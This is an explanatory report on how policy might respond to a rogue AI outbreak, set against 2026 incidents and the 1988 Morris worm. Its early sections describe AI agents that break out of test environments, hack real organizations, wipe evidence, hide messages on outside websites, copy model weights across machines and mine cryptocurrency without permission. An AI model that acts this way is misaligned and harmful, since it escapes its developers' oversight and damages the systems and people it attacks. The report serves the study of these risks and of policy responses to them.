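# How governments, developers and the public would respond to a rogue AI outbreak

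## What a rogue AI outbreak would be, and how close events have come

A rogue AI outbreak would be a persisting or spreading population of self-sustaining AI agents that nobody authorized and nobody can readily shut down. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, opening websites and writing code, and uses the results of each step to choose the next. At present, a person or company pays for the computers an agent runs on and can stop it by ending the process or closing the account. A self-sustaining agent would obtain its own computing power and money and keep running without support from its developer or any operator.

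Under these definitions, the agents must be able to operate without whoever launched them, but they need not have turned against their makers. A fraudster or a hobbyist could launch the first agent on purpose, or a company could launch it through carelessness.

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed an outbreak of this kind, so any prediction of the response has to be based on lesser incidents and older kinds of malicious software. The first widely noticed outbreak might shock governments into imposing rules and restraint, or people might come to tolerate rogue agents much as they do spam.

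### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Headlines in 2026 used "rogue" and "escaped" for events that had little in common. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguished four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to someone else's system, which human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the barriers a developer has set up to confine an agent, typically for a test. In a full escape, the agent would keep running somewhere beyond its developer's control. In insider infiltration, an AI system would work against an organization from a trusted position inside it. Sourbut wrote in October that break-ins and breakouts had already happened, while full escape and infiltration were hypothetical but "perhaps nearby".

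An AI agent can hack real organizations without first forcing its way out of a test environment. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had reached the open internet during supposedly sealed hacking tests and had compromised three real organizations. One model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). Anthropic called this a containment failure, meaning roughly that a route to the internet was already open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, forced their way out of a test environment before they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* pointed out that this was the only breakout among the incidents that companies and testers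 had reported by August, all of which had occurred during tests of hacking ability.

Some of the activity was serious even without a breakout. According to Fortune (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that researchers had traced OpenAI agents to at least 12 more outside websites, which the agents had used as hidden message boards. However, an agent's message on a university's website does not mean that the agent was running there.

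There were still no reports of a full escape by the end of November. Micah Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into an agent that used exploits to break out of containment, a badly configured evaluation, a weakness in how a coding tool trusted its host computer, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these involved an agent that went on supporting itself. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no full escape has happened, since a small population of agents that did little damage might go unnoticed for some time.

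### Copying from machine to machine

To survive outside its developer's systems, an agent needs a copy of its weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and hardware to run them on. In their 2025 paper *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the problem into four parts: acquiring resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and persisting there. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, across these areas. No model could fully replicate itself, though the models were getting better at some of the parts.

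In May 2026 Palisade Research, a security research lab, published a test of the whole sequence. Palisade told agents to break into weakly defended computers and start a working copy of a model there, but did not tell them where the weaknesses were. The best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 81% rate and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%.

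The 81% figure measures how often Claude could take over a machine and get a different model, Qwen, working on it. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private and the agents had no access to them. They copied Qwen instead, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download and run. When Qwen was the attacker, it did copy its own weights. In one run, a mid-sized Qwen model went from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful hop and leaving a working copy in each country. The Qwen runs are probably more troubling for anyone planning a response, because no developer can recall weights that are already public.

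Palisade also built a simulator in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The researchers present this as an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving the model's weights, about 119 gigabytes, around a company's network would probably attract attention. They worried more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks.

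Palisade's agents were also following instructions, so their ability to replicate doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. In an experiment that bears indirectly on this question, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model competing goals for rewriting a shared piece of software, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic had designed the experiment to mirror behavior it had already seen in real use. Malware that copies itself is much less significant than a model that copies itself, so the experiment provides some evidence about how agents behave under conflict but little about escape.

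*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built by a team led from the University of Toronto, that came closer to self-sufficiency. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks relied on. The Toronto worm used an open-weight language model to work out a separate approach for each machine. Whenever it took over a computer with a suitable graphics processor, it installed the model there and used that computer to do the reasoning for copies on weaker machines. It therefore needed no account with an AI company, and each new infection cost its makers nothing.

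The team ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. (Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. They seem to have divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm found.) The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and exploited them.

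The team made the conditions easy by planting common weaknesses on every machine, and it deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It lists patching, isolating infected machines, dividing a network into segments and revoking stolen credentials as ordinary measures that still block such a worm.

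Both experiments depended on powerful processors, which an agent at large would first have to find. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, looked at whether cheap household devices could serve instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they forecast in October that small models might be months away from replicating across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got an AI model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Worms*, describes another demonstration, in which a program split itself among 15 TV boxes and drew a little power from each.

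Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the separate steps, but they made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole sequence in tests that were simpler than the real internet. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, with small replicators possible soon after.

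A worm of this kind would spread slowly, taking days to double, but it would have no central point that anyone could switch off. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month, and defenders would have to clear about a fifth of the infected devices every day just to hold the number steady. That would be hard to achieve if it depended on people who own TV boxes. CBS News' *“AI worms” may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) reported the forecast the next morning, so a wide audience has heard of AI worms before encountering one.

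### Earning money and stealing computing power

An agent can pay for its computing or steal it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that people would launch deliberately, for profit or as an experiment, and then leave to support themselves. They describe four levels of independence. At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computers. At level 2 the agent controls its own funds, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, and breaks even:

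E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is what it spends in that period on running its model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A level 2 agent still stops if its hosting company shuts down its one server. A level 3 agent rents new servers and starts copies of itself, and the population persists as long as new copies appear faster than anyone removes them. Level 4 agents also revise their methods as platforms and defenses change.

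The level 3 condition matters most for an outbreak because it concerns rates. The population could grow even if each copy were easy to remove.

The evidence that agents can reach even level 2 is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a processor at two dollars an hour for that week would have cost $336. They also argue that agents can cover their running costs on a range of tasks, citing the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a professional standard, and a similar benchmark. But most such benchmarks test isolated tasks, whereas an agent that supported itself would have to keep finding work and deal with several services at once. An agent that ran on a closed model such as Claude would also have to buy access unless somebody stole the weights, and Anthropic could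 cut that access off.

Other obstacles remain. Freelance and payment platforms check identities and ban automated accounts, and strangers can trick an agent into sending them its money. Qu and colleagues also expect that people who launch such agents will at first want a share of the income, perhaps through a wallet that all the copies use. A shared wallet would be a weak point, because whoever controls it could cut off the copies' funds.

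Theft avoids most of this. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models online and used them for cryptomining, which turns computing power into digital money. Whether such an agent counts as self-sustaining depends on who collects the proceeds and whether that person can stop it. If a criminal can, the agent is a new tool for an existing kind of crime. An earlier case had no obvious criminal. In a December 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Each ingredient of an outbreak has therefore appeared in a laboratory or in the wild, but nobody has reported all of them together in one population that persists.

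### What might follow

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. Commentators tend to apply the term early. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far while people were still busy discussing it. Under the definition used here, that judgment has to wait until it is clear whether the incident has changed what people do.

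Normalization happens when people come to treat a recurring harm as ordinary. Sourbut describes existing cybercrime in much this way, saying that it does trillions of dollars of damage a year and is "largely manageable". If rogue agents gradually added to that damage, it is not obvious when anyone would object.

There are at least two further outcomes, and both involve substantial action. In a defensive buildup, developers or governments respond to an AI danger by developing or deploying more powerful AI as protection. Writing about the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) suggested that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as a kind of white blood cell. In a misdirected crackdown, governments act forcefully against the wrong target. For example, if the agents in an outbreak run on open weights, legislators might respond by ordering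 the leading companies to guard their closed models better. The order might be sensible on other grounds, but it would do nothing about the copies already running. Sourbut separated the types of rogue activity for a similar reason, worrying that people who confuse them will overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

These outcomes can also occur together. A government could fund defensive agents after an outbreak while the public got used to the losses.

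### Two invented outbreaks

Two imaginary cases will help compare responses. In both, 5,000 self-sustaining agents run on copies of the same open-weight model, spread over hijacked devices and rented servers in many countries. Nobody knows who launched the first agent.

In the quiet outbreak, the agents support themselves through petty fraud. Over a month, each agent takes about $30 from each of a hundred people through false invoices and small card charges, for a total of 500,000 victims and $15 million in losses. Many victims never notice. Those who do mostly ask their bank for a refund, and they have no way of telling that an AI agent was responsible.

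In the disruptive outbreak, some of the agents get into the computers of a regional hospital network, possibly just to find processing power, and the systems fail. For four days, staff have no access to patient records or schedules. Ambulances go to other hospitals and surgeons postpone operations. Nobody dies, and the cost is again $15 million.

The number of agents and the money lost are the same in both cases, so if governments would respond to only one, the size of the outbreak cannot be the reason.

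## When an alarming event changes policy

Political scientists have offered several reasons, other than the size of the damage, why only some disasters lead to new laws. Most of their work concerns American domestic politics, so it may apply less well to other countries.

### Why a ready proposal matters

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington during the late 1970s. He wanted to know how a subject gets onto the government's agenda, the short list of matters officials are seriously attending to at a given time. He concluded that three streams of activity run largely independently.

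In the problem stream, officials learn that something is wrong through statistics, complaints about existing programs or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue over them, often for years before any politician takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood. Smaller changes can matter there too, such as a newly appointed judge or an argument between parties, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

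A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change makes officials receptive. Someone who has been promoting a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has a short time to present it as the answer to the problem under discussion. The proposal usually has to exist already because, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution. They add that most windows close unused.

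If Kingdon was right, governments mostly respond to an alarming event by choosing among proposals that already exist. The resulting law may fit the event poorly, because the best-prepared proposal was written for a different problem. A drawback of his account is that policy windows, the periods when such proposals can be adopted, are much easier to identify afterwards. One can infer a window whenever a law passes, and explain any failure by saying that the window closed early or never opened.

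### Which disasters moved Congress

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for crises, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). His definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, and to harm a particular area or community or reveal the possibility of such harm. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, repeats this definition.

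The last condition matters because officials and industries usually know about a problem first and can describe it as minor or under control. When the public finds out at the same time, officials and industries lose that advantage, and groups that have been calling for change gain evidence for their case. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because he thought nobody could predict how much attention an event would attract.

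He compared four kinds of disaster, tracking news coverage and testimony in Congress. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but Congress mostly discussed relief money, and no strong national group was pressing for ways to limit the damage from the next one. For earthquakes, seismologists and engineers formed such a group, and they used each large earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings.

Organized groups existed on both sides of the debate over oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and pictures of oil-covered birds and otters gave environmental groups a clear advantage over the industry. Congress had been arguing about liability for spills since the mid-1970s, and in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act. DeLeo and colleagues note that the act substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills.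 Nuclear accidents were harder to use this way because they caused little visible damage, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each claim that an accident proved them right.

Organized advocates therefore seem to matter a great deal, though four kinds of disaster are a small sample and differ in other ways. For example, Congress can require safer tankers but has no way to prevent hurricanes, and that alone would push the discussion of hurricanes toward relief.

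### How attention fades, and what remains

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs argued that public concern about a domestic problem usually passes through five stages. At first the problem is bad, but only experts and a few interest groups are worried. Then a dramatic event or series of events alarms the public, and people are confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage they realize how much a solution would cost and that many of them would have to give up benefits. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, anxious or bored and turn to a newer problem. In the final stage the issue gets only occasional attention, although usually more than before the public discovered it.

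Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle. They tended to hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority. They also did not stay exciting, so news coverage dropped once the dramatic scenes stopped. Fraud by AI agents could easily have all these features. Most people would lose nothing to it, and many would be using the same freely available models for their own purposes.

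On this account the public's enthusiasm is temporary, but agencies and programs created during the second stage almost always outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, 1985) found that the US government created and reorganized agencies most often at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a book on eight issues across the twentieth century, including pesticides, smoking and nuclear power. They argued that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short burst.

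*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) sets out their explanation in full, starting with limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so the government can handle thousands at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists. A single interest that dominates one of these communities has a policy monopoly. It keeps that position partly through a simple, favorable image of its work, such as nuclear power as cheap energy run by experts. Small challenges are absorbed, a process the theorists call negative feedback.

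When the image turns bad, people who previously stayed out feel entitled to step in. Opponents who have failed with one committee can try another, or a court, or a state government. Each success attracts more participants, so a modest change can grow into a large one through positive feedback. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings rose together during a period of urban unrest. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three trends was the main cause because they were intertwined.

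Policy change has been compared to dropping grains of sand onto a pile, where the last grain before a landslide may be no bigger than the others. On this view, the size of the response depends much more on how much pressure has already built up than on the size of the event. A string of minor AI incidents could therefore matter more than one dramatic incident, though nobody has a good way to measure the pressure in advance.

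### Later tests

Several later findings give reasons to doubt that a shock will produce reform. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017) suggesting that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates, sometimes including the experience of neighboring places. This counts against the expectation that people get used to repeated harm, and research on near misses and false alarms bears on which effect is stronger. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove that legislators learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programs.

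The best quantitative test of whether alarming events change policy is *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019), which compared US states that had a mass shooting with states that did not. According to Poliquin, the data covered more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws between 1990 and 2014, and legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting.

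In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws enacted by Democratic-controlled legislatures or on laws that tightened restrictions. Presumably many of the Republican legislators saw guns as protection, so they took a shooting as a reason to make guns easier to carry. Politicians who regard powerful AI as the best defense against rogue AI could similarly take an outbreak as a reason to loosen restrictions on AI.

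Mass shootings also cause only a small share of gun deaths, yet they had an outsized influence on legislators compared with other homicides. So deaths that occur together in one place seem to matter more politically than the same number spread out. The disruptive outbreak differs from the quiet one in roughly this way.

DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020 and related them to case numbers. COVID-19 had a profound effect on mentions in both, but the researchers concluded that it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Although it killed millions of people, experts had expected something like it, it was not confined to one place, and it unfolded over months rather than arriving suddenly. By the time the researchers wrote, it had not produced lessons that would clearly apply to similar hazards.

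Attention to slow problems depends more on indicators, such as case counts, than on a single shocking day. Counts that rise fast enough, as they did for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster. A spreading population of AI agents would probably resemble an epidemic more than an oil spill, but no public institution currently counts infections by rogue agents.

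### Getting used to a fault and getting used to a harm

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization can miss a danger that its own engineers have repeatedly observed. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket.

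Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the original design allowed for none, and they found more on later flights. Each time, they treated the damage as a warning, investigated it, decided the safety margin was still large enough, formally accepted the risk and kept launching. After a few rounds, they were comparing new damage with what previous flights had survived rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the managers involved were mostly following NASA's rules, and if she was right, stricter enforcement of those rules would not have saved the crew.

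NASA's engineers treated the absence of a disaster as evidence that there would not be one, and people outside the agency couldn't check their reasoning. A public that gets used to a harm is in a different position. People who put up with fraudulent card charges, for example, know roughly what those charges cost them, and no one formally declares the losses acceptable. Their tolerance may even be sensible if stopping the fraud would cost more than the fraud does.

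An AI company could make NASA's mistake if its agents kept getting onto the internet during tests without doing much damage, and its staff came to see this as normal. That would make a serious accident more likely, and the accident might alarm a public that had never heard of the earlier cases. If the public had grown used to such cases, each new one would be less newsworthy and less likely to cause alarm.

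### What Three Mile Island changed

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant, is a useful check on all these theories because people often say it ended reactor construction in the United States.

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open and cooling water poured out. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

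In 1977, the kind of valve that failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also reduced the emergency water, but they caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

The containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the roughly two million people nearby received an average dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. But for several days the officials in charge gave confused and conflicting accounts. The governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

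Regulation changed quickly after the accident. The commission required better training for operators, clearer control-room displays and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. It also placed more of its own inspectors at the plants, and companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The accident probably caused most of these changes, because the new rules addressed specific failures that investigators had found. However, the commission had authorized the resident inspector program in 1977 and was already introducing it when the accident led to its expansion.

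The decline in orders that ended reactor construction in the United States began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the US Energy Information Administration, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Orders had fallen by roughly 95% before the accident, and utilities had also canceled dozens of earlier ones. After the 1973 oil shock, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, while interest rates and building costs rose.

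Nuclear power's political decline also began several years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Baumgartner and Jones contrast the optimism of 1955 with the public's conviction two decades later that nuclear power was dangerous. In 1974, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident alone cannot explain why there were no new orders for almost three decades afterward. It probably made things worse, since plants then under construction faced new requirements and long delays, but nobody can say whether orders would have recovered without it. The same caution will apply to crediting an AI outbreak for any law passed after it, particularly if legislators had already drafted the law and were close to having the votes.

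### Five questions for an outbreak

These theories overlap enough to suggest five questions about any outbreak. The table applies them to the two invented cases, each with 5,000 agents and $15 million in losses.

| Question | Quiet outbreak | Disruptive outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Is it sudden? | No. Small losses build up over a month. | Yes. Hospital systems fail and everyone hears about it. |
| Is the harm concentrated? | No. 500,000 people lose about $30 each. | Yes. It falls on one region's hospitals and patients. |
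| Is the cause clear? | No. Victims see ordinary fraud. | Not at first. It looks like a criminal attack. |
| Are there organized advocates? | Hardly any. Few people would campaign over $30. | Yes. Hospitals have lobbyists, and groups worried about AI would join in. |
| Is a proposal ready? | Probably only general measures against fraud. | Probably, but mostly for hospital security. |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much weight each deserves. The disruptive outbreak is clearly more likely to get a response, but the response depends heavily on what people think caused it. If investigators took six months to establish that AI agents were responsible, Congress might already have treated the event as another criminal attack on a hospital and passed a law on that basis.

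The quiet outbreak could also become a sudden event if a security company connected the fraudulent charges and announced that 5,000 AI agents were supporting themselves and that nobody could shut them down. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal a possible future harm, so the announcement might qualify even though the victims had lost little. Banks would have paid many of the refunds, but $15 million is trivial next to what they already lose to fraud, so pressure for new policy would more likely come from people who were already worried about AI. They would need a proposal that dealt with copies of an open-weight model already running in many countries, which would be much harder to have ready than rules on hospital security or card refunds.

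## The Morris worm of 1988: a response team and a prosecution

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a program he had written to copy itself across the Internet. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and military sites, and by the next morning the program had reached thousands of them. It was the first major attack on the network as a whole, and nobody had a plan for responding to one.

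### Why a program with no destructive code crashed computers

The worm broke in through flaws in two common programs, one that delivered email and one that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited settings that let computers on a local network accept one another's users without a password. It deleted no files. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court ruling in his case, Morris wanted to demonstrate that network security was inadequate, and he designed the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. When he apologized in 2008, he said instead that he had wanted to estimate the size of the Internet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris*.

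To go unnoticed, the worm had to avoid filling a computer with copies of itself. Each new copy was therefore supposed to check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two would shut down. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking the signal of an existing copy, so he made about one copy in seven keep running regardless. He thought the extra copies would do little harm, because the worm was erased whenever a computer shut down, which most did every week or two.

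Morris badly underestimated how often copies would attack the same machine. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, reported in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed for good. Spafford also found that a copy due to shut down first spent a long time guessing passwords, and that the check for other copies could fail on a busy machine. Overloaded computers therefore tended to become more overloaded. On one machine at the University of Utah, the queue of programs waiting to run reached about 100, when it was normally below 10.

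A test on a few computers would probably not have revealed the mistake, because attacks on each machine increased with the number of infected machines elsewhere. Still, the worm's wide spread was deliberate. Spafford pointed out that the code contained no means of stopping the worm and that starting it took a complicated command.

### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Most accounts say the worm infected about 6,000 computers. In *Computer Security* (1989), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programs for Congress, traced this figure to MIT. Someone there had estimated that the worm infected 10% of MIT's machines, and others reportedly applied that percentage to the whole Internet. But the worm could infect only two families of computer, and the share of those machines varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put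 the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's estimate of under 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

The true number was probably well below 6,000, but no organization was responsible for counting, and newspapers were still printing the 6,000 figure at Morris's sentencing a year and a half later. An early guess about the number of rogue agents could last just as long. Estimates of the worm's cost are even less reliable. The Harvard researcher's range ran from $100,000 to $10 million, and the lower figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500.

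### Two days of improvised repair

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the worm within hours. At 2:38 on Thursday morning, Eastern time, a Berkeley programmer warned a mailing list that the network was under attack, and before 6:00 another sent out a partial fix. Morris had meanwhile asked a friend at Harvard for help. At 3:34 the friend anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that they took more than a day to arrive.

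Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes. Spafford could not read his email that morning because the worm had overloaded Purdue's machines, and he mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault. Later that day his colleagues worked out one of the worm's methods of attack, but an email error kept their explanation from leaving the university.

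Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening. University researchers who already knew one another did most of the work of stopping it, and GAO reported that government staff played a small part. The network's small size helped. A few dozen people understood the software well enough to repair it, and most of those running infected machines were at least willing to listen to them.

### A response team with no authority

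Two officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the Internet's forerunner, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT. One of them, William Scherlis, then proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). On November 14, twelve days after the worm's release, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the institute went on to host the team.

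DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in December, and its coordination center still uses the CERT name. Spafford wrote that a separate break-in on November 29 had prompted DARPA to set up the team. But GAO dated CERT's creation to mid-November, before the break-in, so the worm is the likelier cause. The break-in may have hurried the announcement.

The center began with five people, who could call on more than 100 outside specialists. It passed on warnings and fixes and gave people somewhere to report an attack. GAO noted that it had no authority and could only make recommendations. That is probably much of the reason it was set up so quickly, since DARPA could fund it without a new law and no company or university had to give anything up. The Department of Energy began setting up a similar center in February 1989, and many governments later did the same.

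GAO's report followed in June 1989. A House subcommittee chairman had made the original request on October 14, 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm, so Congress presumably already had some interest in the subject. GAO criticized weak passwords, the lack of anyone in charge of security across the Internet, and software vendors, several of which had reportedly still not supplied fixes more than a month after the worm. One major vendor told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 versions and that sending it to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

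Prompt fixes would not have been enough either. In November and December 1988, intruders used another known flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the research company Mitre. Livermore was waiting for a vendor's fix. Mitre had installed the fix on many computers but had missed the one the intruders found.

GAO recommended that the president's science adviser set up a group of federal agencies to provide policy and coordination. The group was to seek the vendors' involvement, but GAO did not propose that the government require anything of them.

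### The case against Morris

The New York Times named Morris three days after the worm's release, but the Justice Department took more than eight months to indict him. John Markoff (1989) reported in *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* that department officials disagreed about whether they could prove the charges, and that the law required them to show Morris meant to cripple the network. The federal prosecutor in Syracuse considered letting Morris plead guilty to a misdemeanor, but superiors in Washington apparently resisted because they wanted to send a signal about computer crime.

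Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The relevant part made it a crime to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damage information or prevent others from using the machine, if the losses were $1,000 or more. Morris testified that a programming error had sent an experiment out of control. A jury convicted him in January 1990, the first jury conviction under the act. A judge had already convicted Herbert Zinn, a Chicago teenager who broke into military and AT&T computers and got nine months in prison, according to the hacker magazine Phrack (1989).

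Prosecutors asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Roanoke Times (1990). The judge gave Morris three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as to the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had required proof of the defendant's state of mind for each part of the offense, but in 1986 Congress kept that requirement only for the access. So the government had to prove that Morris meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to stop them working.

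Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his existing access, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges replied that he had used the email program to get into computers rather than to send mail, and that his worm had guessed passwords on computers where he had no account. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Computer scientists disagreed bitterly about the punishment. Spafford wrote in 1991 that excusing vandalism because its author meant no harm would encourage more of it. According to Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now*, Spafford later changed his mind about the sentence and told a reporter that it was too harsh and that Morris deserved to be considered for a pardon.

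### Why software makers and network access went unregulated

Congress imposed no security duties on software makers after the worm, and the government set no new limits on who could connect to the network. One likely reason is that few people used the network, so the worm directly affected almost no voters. GAO cited an estimate of just over half a million users, equal to about 0.2% of the American population, and most of them worked in research.

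The users were also unlikely to campaign for restrictions, because they valued an open network and had just used it to defeat the worm. Spafford argued that making communication harder, or limiting access to technical details, would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to fight the next attack.

No proposal for regulating vendors was ready either when the policy window opened. A computer crime law already existed, and the proposals in Congress would have extended it. GAO described two bills that would have punished people who spread harmful programs and let victims sue them. Neither became law. Officials used the law they had and added a small team that nobody opposed, which is roughly what one would expect from Kingdon's account of policymaking.

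Much of the argument after the worm was about Morris, the student who released it and faced a possible prison term. Spafford reported that some people wanted to punish the vendors and operators for sloppy security, and even to reward Morris. Spafford compared blaming the operators to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. That seems fair to a university department with no security expert, but it is much less convincing as a defense of companies that shipped an email program with a testing feature switched on, which let outsiders run commands.

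We can't tell from one case how much each of these reasons mattered. Later worms arrived when far more people were online, so they are a better test of whether the number of users made the difference.

### How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came to cover so much

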